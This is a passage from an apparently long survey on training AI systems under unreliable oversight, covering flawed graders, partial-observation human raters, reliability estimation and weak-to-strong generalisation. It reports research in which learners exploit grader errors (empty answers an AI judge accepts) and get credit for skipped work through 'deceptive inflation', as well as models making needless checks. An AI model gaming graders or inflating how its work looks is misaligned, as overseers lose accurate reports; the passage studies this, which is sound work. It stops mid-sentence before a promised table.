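So rare triggers sometimes disappear, but a low initial error rate doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the learner answers a hard problem correctly 0.1% of the time. Another 1% of its answers are wrong in a way the grader always accepts, and the grader correctly rejects the rest. The false-positive rate is about 1%, so J is 0.99. The table shows the fine-tuning formula's results at λ = 0.1.

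| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| After training with full rewards | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% |
| After training with all rewards halved | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| After training with only the mistaken reward halved | 89.9% | 6.1% | 4.0% |

A perfect grader would have raised the share of right answers to 96%. With full rewards from the flawed grader, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to over 99% and J fell almost to zero. An audit before training would have found the grader nearly perfect, because the learner had not yet produced the answers that the grader gets wrong.

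Halving all the rewards, which is the same as doubling λ, doesn't help. As in the multiplication experiment, the odds between two accepted answers stay the same, here 10 to 1, and the right answer becomes less common too. In GRPO, a uniform discount has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Discounting only the mistaken reward works much better because the right answer then earns more than the wrong one. Egashira and colleagues saw the same effect in training. When the harmful word earned a mistaken reward only half the time, the learner stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal.

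Even among similar graders, the one that makes fewer errors can lead to worse training. Egashira and colleagues changed one grader to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. The grader then accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the learner to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

Graders used in practice also make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which training against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics, mostly because the learner started giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

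Some systematic false positives are harmless. Gupta and Joshi also describe incomplete code tests that raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, apparently because the learner never found a way to exploit the gaps. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the learner can find the error and reproduce it.

Occasionally using a trusted grader can limit the damage. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect grader for one step in ten mostly meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the learner usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

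### Human graders who see only part of what happened

A careful human grader can make exploitable errors because they do not see everything the learner did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that knows what it did and a person who sees only a partial record, such as a log. The person forms a belief about what happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Standard training on these ratings maximises how good the behaviour looks to the person.

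One example is an assistant that installs software. By default, the log shows only errors, so a blank log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success but is a nuisance to read. Suppose installation works 90% of the time. A success is worth 6, a failure −4 and skipping 0, and the long log subtracts 2. How good each option looks to the person reading the log depends on how likely they think it is that a blank log means success.

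| Option | True value | Apparent value if the person thinks 30% | Apparent value if the person thinks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 5.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Install with the long log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The default log is actually best but never looks best to the person. If the person is trusting, the learner gets credit for work it skipped. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the learner looks better than the best behaviour would, and the person overestimates it more. If the person is sceptical, the learner wastes effort proving itself. They call this *overjustification*: the person underestimates the learner less than they would the best behaviour, but the learner's true value is lower.

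They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances leads to worse behaviour than the best possible, as long as the same events always look the same to the person. In the proof, apparent value minus true value equals the person's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The learner's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the learner. The average overestimate must therefore be larger, the average underestimate smaller, or both.

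More graders reading the same log wouldn't help. The person's belief may have been reasonable at first, because blank logs may really have meant success 90% of the time before training led the learner to skip the installation. If the person always knew exactly how the learner behaves and reasoned perfectly, the learner's apparent performance would match its actual performance on average.

A learner can recover some of the lost information if it knows what the person believes. The sceptical person, for example, gives a blank log a 30% chance of meaning success. Their ratings imply a value of −4 for a failure with the default log, −6 for a failure with the long log, 4 for a success with the long log, and 1.8 for a blank log. The two failures show that the long log lowers the value by 2, so a success without it must be worth 6. The value of a blank log, 1.8, equals 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (value of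 skipping), so skipping must be worth 0. The learner now has all the true values and can choose the default log.

This works only if the record distinguishes between the possibilities well enough. In another of their examples, the assistant can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the ratings determine only an average of the two values. Even a learner that knows the person's beliefs exactly could conclude that hiding errors is desirable.

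In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues, who ran the tests, attribute one of the three to luck, since the ratings didn't determine which behaviour was best. They also prove that when the ratings do determine this, a small enough error in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The error can still grow considerably. In the installation example, if the trusting person's real figure is 90% but the learner assumes 95%, the learner would put the value of skipping at −6 instead of 0.

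Outside such small examples, nobody can list everything a person might believe about what a system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of broader features of the behaviour. The paper cites an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could credit their approval to grasping the ball instead of to the hand's actual position. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent what people believe, but they have not tested the idea.

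## Estimating an overseer's reliability from data

Debiased losses, tempered likelihoods and the choice formula all require an estimate of the overseer's reliability. A learner can try to estimate this from the overseer's own judgements, but one ambiguity remains no matter how many judgements it collects.

Suppose an overseer labels a long list of two-answer questions and makes random errors. From the labels alone, a learner can't distinguish an overseer who is right 80% of the time from one who is wrong 80% of the time. If the true answer to a question is A and the overseer's accuracy is c, the label A has probability c. If the true answer is B and the accuracy is 1 − c, the label A has probability 1 − (1 − c), which is also c. Reversing every true answer and replacing c with 1 − c therefore leaves the probability of every possible set of labels unchanged.

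Repeated labels narrow down c but don't remove this ambiguity. An overseer with accuracy c who judges a question twice, with independent errors, gives the same label both times with probability c² + (1 − c)². The 68% agreement rate found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would fit an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.2. Comparisons between options add more ambiguities. Xing proves that passively collected comparisons can't separate people's rewards from their attention and their default biases.

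The learner needs other information to break the tie. It can start with a prior that favours accurate overseers, test the overseer on questions with known answers, observe what happens when it follows the overseer's advice, or compare several overseers.

An overseer who is right 80% of the time (c = 0.8) and one who is right 20% of the time (c = 0.2) explain the same labels equally well, so labels never change the odds between them. If a designer gives the first a probability of 95% and the second 5%, and has no view about the answers, these probabilities will be the same after a million labels. Most methods rely on an unstated prior, since any model with a positive β assumes that people usually choose the better option. That assumption is wrong for questions that mislead most people, like those used by Horter and colleagues, where simulated labels were right only 25% of the time.

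### Questions with known answers

A few questions with known answers are enough to rule out reversal, where the overseer is wrong more often than right. If an overseer gets 16 of 20 such questions right, the odds of c = 0.8 over c = 0.2 rise by a factor of 4^12, about 17 million. But that score is compatible with any accuracy from about 58% to 92%, and measuring c to within four percentage points takes about 400 questions. The same idea applies to choices, where β can be fitted using known rewards.

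Horter and colleagues used known answers to check a second overseer, the language model that judged whether each label was biased. They showed it both responses, in both orders, and calculated D, the estimated probability that the annotator's choice reflected a cognitive bias. Each comparison then got its own rationality coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

Here t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 at D = 0.1 and 0.02 at D = 0.9. D depends on the response the annotator chose, so an annotator who avoids the trap in a misleading question still gets almost full weight.

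For some biases, the judge consistently called the sound answer biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. Twenty examples are enough to tell whether to reverse a judge that is right or wrong 80% of the time. For a judge that is right 55% of the time, they lead to the wrong choice about a quarter of the time, but there is also little to gain from such a judge. Since β never falls below zero, the method can ignore a suspect label but can't reverse it.

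### Observed consequences and the Advise algorithm

In some tasks, the learner can check advice against results. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on Advise, an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013. A trainer marks the learner's actions as right or wrong, and each mark is correct with probability C, the trainer's *consistency*. If an action has Δ more "right" marks than "wrong" ones in a given situation, Advise multiplies its probability by

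(C/(1 − C))^Δ

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the odds formula with C as the assumed accuracy, and the learner's own experience serves as the prior. Suppose that experience favours going left over going up by 4 to 1, but the trainer has marked "up" as right three more times than wrong. At C = 0.8, the marks count for a factor of 64, and "up" leads by 16 to 1. At C = 0.6, they count for only 3.4, and "left" stays slightly ahead.

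Advise needs someone to supply C, the trainer's reliability. Erskine and colleagues tested the effect of wrong values in a small Pac-Man game with simulated trainers. The learner always assumed C = 0.8, while the real value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The learner did poorly whenever the real value differed from 0.8. The test covered only over-trust, since the trainer was never more reliable than the learner assumed.

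Their extension estimates C separately for each trainer:

1. Start with the learner's current policy as its belief about which action is best in each situation.
2. Count how many of each trainer's marks are right and wrong under that belief. If an action has a 70% chance of being best, a "right" mark for it counts as 0.7 of a correct mark and 0.3 of a wrong one.
3. Update each trainer's estimated consistency from these counts and a prior.
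4. Update the belief about the best actions, giving more weight to the more consistent trainers, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

This learner did well at all four true values of C. When C was 0.8, it did slightly worse than the learner that assumed the right value, so a designer who knows C should use that value.

The learner can use both the prior and the game's rewards to decide between the two explanations. The prior is equivalent to 100 earlier marks, 90 of them correct. If a trainer is right only 30% of the time, and the learner can already tell which marks are right, the estimate after n marks is about (90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n). It falls below one half only after 200 marks. The learner can then tell from the rewards that the trainer is misleading, because actions marked as wrong keep winning points. A language model trained only on preferences has no comparable check.

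### Several overseers and signed trust

A second and third overseer allow a learner to estimate reliability from agreement. If two overseers with accuracies c₁ and c₂ make independent random errors, they agree with probability a = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). Rearranging gives

2a − 1 = (2c₁ − 1) × (2c₂ − 1)

Suppose the first and second overseers agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Writing cᵢ for overseer i's accuracy, the products (2cᵢ − 1)(2cⱼ − 1) for these pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2c₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.9 or 0.1. The other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7 in the first case, and 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. With three overseers, the agreement rates therefore determine every accuracy, except that replacing each accuracy c with 1 − c would fit them equally well.

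*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward learning. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, replaces β in the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate trust value α for each expert. The learner follows experts with a positive α, ignores those with an α near zero, and reverses the choices of those with a negative α. The method learns the reward and the trust values together. An expert's α rises when the expert's choices match the current reward estimate and falls when they contradict it.

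As with accuracy, reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value does not change the probabilities. The scale is also ambiguous, as it is with β, which is why Yamagata and colleagues estimate only the ratios between trainers' β values in *Relatively Rational* (2024). Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1, which leaves only the sign undetermined.

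The starting point of training then determines the sign of the estimated reward. If the estimate starts at zero for every option and all experts start with equal trust, the first update works like a majority vote on the sign. If the estimate starts with large random values, the learner begins by trusting whichever experts happen to agree with those values. The table shows how often 200 simulated runs found the right sign.

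| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In tests of every possible mixture of ten experts, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal in size, and it learned the reversed reward when reversed experts outnumbered reliable ones. Experts who answered at random had little effect on whether it learned the correct or the reversed reward.

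In a simulated robot task with three reliable experts and one reversed one, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%. The same system without trust values stayed near zero. A reversed expert can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average score was 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed one. It was 263 when a third random expert replaced the reversed one.

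All these experts were simulated, and each had one fixed level of reliability. An expert who reversed only some answers got a trust value near zero or slightly above, because a single number can't represent someone who is reliable on one topic and wrong on another. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that their method assumes a shared goal. If a minority of annotators has different values, the method may treat them as adversaries and train the system to do the opposite of what they want.

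### Joint beliefs about the world and the expert

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees the results of an expert's actions but not the actions themselves. The learner faces a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. Each hypothesis specifies how likely every outcome is under every action. A learner that fully trusts the expert assumes that each outcome came from the best action, so it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that outcome under the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.

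For example, suppose there are two actions, X and Y, and two possible worlds:

| | X wins | Y wins | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (the truth) | 80% | 40% | X |
| World 2 | 40% | 60% | Y |

A trusting learner expects the expert to win 80% of the time in World 1 and 60% in World 2. Let ε be the share of the expert's choices that are not the best action. In World 1, the expert actually wins with probability 0.8 − 0.4ε. The learner's belief settles on the world whose expected win rate is closer to this actual rate in KL divergence. The last column assumes even starting odds.

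| ε | Expert's real win rate | Learner settles on | Typical number of outcomes to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | World 1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 76% | World 1 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 72% | World 1 | 350 |
| 0.3 | 68% | World 2 | 175 |

When ε is below about 0.23, the expert's mistakes only slow the learner down. Above that, more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong world, and it will keep choosing Y if it relies on the expert alone. More generally, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe slow learning when the expert is mildly imperfect and confident error once contamination passes a threshold that depends on the problem. They illustrate confident error with an adversary who deliberately imitates another world, but the example above shows that honest mistakes can also cause it.

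Their remedy is to hold joint beliefs about the world and the expert's policy, meaning how often the expert takes each action. Under a given pair of hypotheses, the probability of an outcome is

Σ (share of the expert's choices that go to the action) × (probability of the outcome under that action)

In the example, a win rate of 68% now points to World 1, with an expert who chooses X 70% of the time, because no policy in World 2 can win more than 60%. But a win rate of 56% fits both World 1 with X chosen 40% of the time and World 2 with X chosen 20% of the time. The learner can't tell which is true from the expert's outcomes, so it has to try the actions itself. The calculation is too complex to do exactly in general, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues approximate it with a large sample of possible pairs of world and expert policy, each weighted by how well it explains the outcomes.

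They also let the learner choose its evidence, assuming that each round it can process either its own result or the expert's, but not both. It picks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the best action more. Suppose it considers both worlds equally likely and tries each action half the time. Its own result is then worth 0.077 bits on average, a trusted expert's 0.035 bits, and that of an expert it believes chooses at random only 0.007 bits. The learner therefore needs no separate rule to place less value on listening to an expert it distrusts.

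Even a flawless expert's results don't show which action is best if the best action has the same outcomes in every world. In experiments with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, the learner detected this and used only its own results. When the worlds differed randomly, choosing between sources lowered its *regret* (the reward lost compared with always taking the best action) by 12% and 8% compared with learners that used only one source. When the best action always produced one telltale outcome, its regret was 99% lower than that of a learner without an expert.

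In the test of trust, the expert took the best of 20 actions half the time and a random action otherwise. In worlds of the telltale kind, a learner that assumed a flawless expert had high regret throughout. The learner with joint beliefs detected that the expert was flawed and relied on its own results. This avoided the harm, but the learner also stopped using an expert who was right more than half the time. One reason may be the prior, which treats the expert's habits as independent of which action is best. Under that prior, the expert's preference for an action is no evidence that the action is good, so the learner can model what the expert does but cannot represent that the expert is probably competent.

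### Reliability that changes

An overseer's reliability can change as people tire or sensors wear out, so *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) treats an adviser's reliability, β, as part of the hidden state that the learner tracks. The learner considers five values of β (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and updates its belief about them after each suggestion. None of these values is negative, so the learner's prior, rather than the data, rules out a systematically misleading adviser. The learner already knows its goal and how good each action is in each situation, so apart from β, it is unsure only about which situation it is in.

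They first measured how much reward was lost by assuming a fixed wrong value, using a pursuit game called Tag and two versions of RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The table gives the loss per round compared with assuming the right value.

| Task | Assuming β = 5 when it is 1 | Assuming β = 1 when it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| RockSample, free sensor | 8.6 | 1.0 |
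| RockSample, costly sensor | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Over-trusting the adviser lost more in all three cases. With the free sensor, it scored 15.0, while ignoring the adviser scored 21.6. The learner that estimated β always scored within 0.1 of a learner given the correct value, but the correct value was always among the candidates on its list.

When β changed during the game, a learner that assumed it was constant adjusted slowly, because new evidence had to outweigh all the evidence from the earlier period. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore assume a 5% chance at every step that β has changed. Each alternative value then keeps a probability of at least about 1%, so a run of bad suggestions can quickly change the learner's estimate. The disadvantage is that, without new suggestions, the learner's belief is almost back to uniform after 33 steps, about the length of one round of Tag.

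The learner could also decide when to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, where asking used up a turn, a learner that assumed β = 5 made 22 requests per round to an adviser who answered at random. The learner that estimated a constant β soon stopped asking and averaged 0.3 requests. The one that allowed β to change kept checking and averaged 5.8.

In RockSample, where each request carried a 1-point penalty, neither learner that estimated β ever asked for advice, even when the adviser was excellent. A learner that assumed β = 5 scored 11.8 with that adviser, compared with 10.2 without advice. Because they never asked, the learners that estimated β could not discover this gain.

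### Whether language models rely on partners appropriately

A learner also has to act sensibly on its estimate. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this in seven language models with 324 scenarios. In each, the model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a task, check the work or help. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so the best decision can be calculated. The scenarios therefore test how models use evidence about a partner more than whether they can estimate reliability from scratch.

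GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99% of the time and got all three decisions right in 314 scenarios. The other six models chose correctly between 81% and 93% of the time, and their errors were of several kinds:

- **Needless checks.** In 32 scenarios, it was best not to test the partner first. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests by all models, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision.
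- **Missed chances to learn.** In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to accept a slightly higher immediate cost to find out how good a partner was. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did this and Sonnet did it once. Yet in seven matched scenarios that offered similar information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time.
- **Excessive reactions.** Sonnet always changed its decision when new evidence called for a change, but it sometimes chose more protection than the evidence justified. In one scenario, it moved to a stricter contract after the partner had succeeded.

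In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would have calculated, but this helped little. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. A better estimate of the partner's reliability alone would therefore not have fixed these models' decisions.

### Shared errors

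Estimates based on agreement assume that overseers err independently. Suppose three overseers have a common blind spot, a set of questions on which they all give the same wrong answer. On all other questions, each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agreement formula then gives these estimates:

| Share of questions in the blind spot | Agreement between two overseers | Estimated accuracy | Real accuracy |
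|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| 40% | 89% | 94% | 54% |
| 60% | 93% | 96% | 36% |

As the blind spot grows, the overseers agree more and the estimate rises, while their real accuracy falls.

The learner can also end up distrusting the best overseer. Suppose a new overseer, who has no blind spot and is right 90% of the time on every question, replaces one of the three. If the blind spot covers 20% of questions, the formula rates the new overseer at 71% and the other two at 92%, although the other two are right only 72% of the time. If it covers more than about 44%, the new overseer disagrees with the others more often than not. A method with signed trust would then give the new overseer a negative value and learn the opposite of what they say.

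In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that a learner can judge feedback by its own learning process, lowering its trust when its behaviour and uncertainty fluctuate incoherently. In their experiments, trust fell while rewards were corrupted and recovered afterwards. But a shared bias is consistent, so learning from it could look stable. The researchers note that a learner can converge stably on wrong beliefs, and they don't claim that the method works when the error leaves no trace in the learning process.

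Testing overseers on questions with known answers can reveal shared mistakes that their agreement hides. If they share mistakes on 20% of questions, each should get about 46 of 50 test questions right according to an estimate based on agreement, but will actually get about 36, a difference far too large to be chance. This works only if the test questions resemble the rest. Designers tend to know the answers to the easier questions, so the test may miss shared mistakes, which are more likely on questions that are hard to check.

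## When the learner knows more than the overseer

On the questions that are hardest to check, a capable learner often knows more than its overseer. If it trains on the overseer's labels for those questions, trusting them too much can make it lose knowledge it already had. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future system more capable than they are. Researchers call the overseer a *weak supervisor* and the learner a *student*. If the student ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from, they call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

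### A strong student with a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor, and it then labels a new set of examples, with some mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done.

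The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Fine-tuning on the labels even made some chess students worse. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to real preference training.

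A student can be more accurate than the labels it trains on because random errors largely cancel out over many labels. A pretrained student also already has much of the ability it needs, so the labels mainly have to specify the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that scores 60% could reach 75% when trained by a supervisor that scores 70%. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from earlier theory: the student can represent more than the supervisor, has stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stops training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors.

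### Signs that students copy errors

Burns and colleagues found several signs that students copied their supervisors' errors. One was that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of that benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory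 and warns against training too long on weak labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to predict. To test how much predictability matters, Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. The student barely improved on the supervisor when the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student was much more accurate than its labels when the same number of errors came from flipping labels at random.

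They also made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding its verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the verdict.

### Letting the student keep its own answers

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying with a *confidence loss*, which partly replaces the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer. Each example asks whether some statement is correct. Let q be the supervisor's probability that it is, and let h be 1 if the student currently leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no. The student trains towards the target

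(1 − α) × q + α × h

where α is the weight on its own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.9 and the student leans towards no.

| α | Target for the student |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 |

With this loss, the strongest student trained by the weakest supervisor recovered a median of nearly 80% of the gap, up from about 25%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes.

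The formula doesn't account for whether the student is right, so it can also entrench the student's mistakes. Once α reaches 0.5, even a supervisor that is certain of the opposite answer can't push the target past one half. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training for the largest students, so a label could directly overturn a student's answer only during roughly the first 13% of training. After that, the student's answer could still change because of what it learned from other examples, or because of a rule that half of the examples in each batch must count as yes, which stops the student from settling on the same answer to everything.

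Whether this helps depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, the student is then right in 73% of their disagreements. If instead the student is right 60% of the time and the supervisor 70%, the student is right in only 39% of their disagreements, and a high α preserves more errors than it prevents. The experiments fit this account, since the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and could do harm on tasks where larger models were less accurate even with correct labels.

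A single α also distrusts every label equally. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead trains a classifier to predict which questions the student can answer. The student trains on its own answers to those questions and on the supervisor's labels for the rest. This did better than the methods it was compared with on three benchmarks, though a classifier error can still entrench a wrong answer.

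### Trust functions

The supervisor may also have information about which of its labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use the supervisor's internal states, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Their method works as follows:

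1. Have the supervisor answer questions with known answers, and mark each response right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict these marks from the supervisor's internal state at the end of its response. This network is the *trust function*.
3. Have the supervisor label new questions, and use the trust function to estimate the probability that each label is right.
4. Keep the labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

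The table shows the percentage of test questions that students answered correctly. Within each row, every trained student had the same number of examples.

| Student and task | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
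| Qwen3-14B, chess | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The 13-billion-parameter student learned general knowledge from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor that scored only 43.1%. Filtering the supervisor's labels closed almost the whole gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones. Selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence gave 75.1%, or 77.9% when the supervisor first saw a few worked examples. In mathematics, training on unfiltered labels made the student worse than it was before, while training on trusted labels improved it by more than 5 points.

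These results also show a weakness in the measure used by Burns and colleagues. By that measure, the 13-billion-parameter student would have recovered 81% of the gap before any training, because it knew much more than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much the student improves with training, as a share of how much it improves when trained on correct labels. The student scores 12% with unfiltered labels and 96% with trusted ones.

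The general-knowledge result may be partly due to overlapping data. The trust function learned from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and the student trained on five other tests. The trust function ranked a correct label above an incorrect one at least 99.6% of the time on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, compared with 78% and 69% on the other two tests. The large training collection that comes with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used it, as the size of their training set suggests, the trust function may have learned from the correct answers to some of the same questions.

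Trust functions also transfer poorly to a new type of task. With a different supervisor, a trust function trained on MMLU ranked pairs of labels correctly 92% of the time on the five other multiple-choice tests. One trained on chess puzzles ranked pairs correctly only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%.

In chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, so removing errors can't be the whole explanation. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, but the largest student scored only 35.9% when trained on unfiltered labels with the same mix of difficulty, compared with 44.1% on trusted labels. Replacing the few wrong moves among the trusted labels with the official solutions lowered its score slightly, to 43.6%. Some of the "wrong" moves were at least as good as the official ones. Most of the gain must therefore have come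 from which puzzles the trust function selected, so a trust score can be useful for reasons that have little to do with whether the labels are correct.

The number of labels to keep is another decision. In the general-knowledge tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. They needed the correct answers to count these, though not to select them. For practical use, they suggest checking a small sample of labels from the new task and choosing the lowest trust threshold at which

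share of wrong labels in the sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

stays below an acceptable limit. Here n is the number of sampled labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds this bound. If 4% of 500 such labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the bound is 9.5%. In their test with a limit of 10%, the rule kept 16% of the labels. The guarantee holds for a threshold chosen in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens it.

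Nobody can read a person's internal states in this way, so the method doesn't apply directly to human overseers. A developer might use other signs of reliability, such as how long someone took to answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different value

Knowing a supervisor's exact accuracy may not be enough to tell how useful its labels are. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that fit the labels by least squares, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. In this setting, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and averages out the rest.

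For example, a teacher who gives extra marks for long essays will pass on that bias to any student that can measure length. If the teacher instead favors neat handwriting, a student that sees only typed text can't learn the bias, as long as handwriting is unrelated to anything in the text.

In Li and Cai's numerical example, the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, because it can't represent the truth fully. The supervisors have an average error of 5 in both cases:

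| Error the student can copy | Error it can't copy | Supervisors' error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The student does better than its supervisors in the top row and worse in the bottom row. With unlimited labels, a student that could represent everything would copy its supervisors perfectly and so have an error of exactly 5. It helps if the student can easily represent the truth but not the supervisors' mistakes. Pretraining may produce such a student, which would fit the hope of Burns and colleagues that weak labels bring out what a strong model already knows.

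With several supervisors, the usual approach is to give more weight to the more accurate ones. Li and Cai show that this can make the avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than it would be with the best weights. Weighting by accuracy goes wrong when one supervisor makes large errors that the student would ignore, because it almost discards that supervisor, whose labels may be the best ones to learn from.

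### Identical data, opposite weights

A learner might hope to find the best weights by studying the supervisors' answers and training many trial students on them. Li and Cai construct a case in which this can't work. Each question has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors answer

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
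supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The correct answer is u/2 + v in World 1 and −u/2 − v in World 2. The questions, the supervisors' answers and every trial student are the same in both worlds. The table shows the student's error when it trains on a weighted average of the two supervisors' answers.

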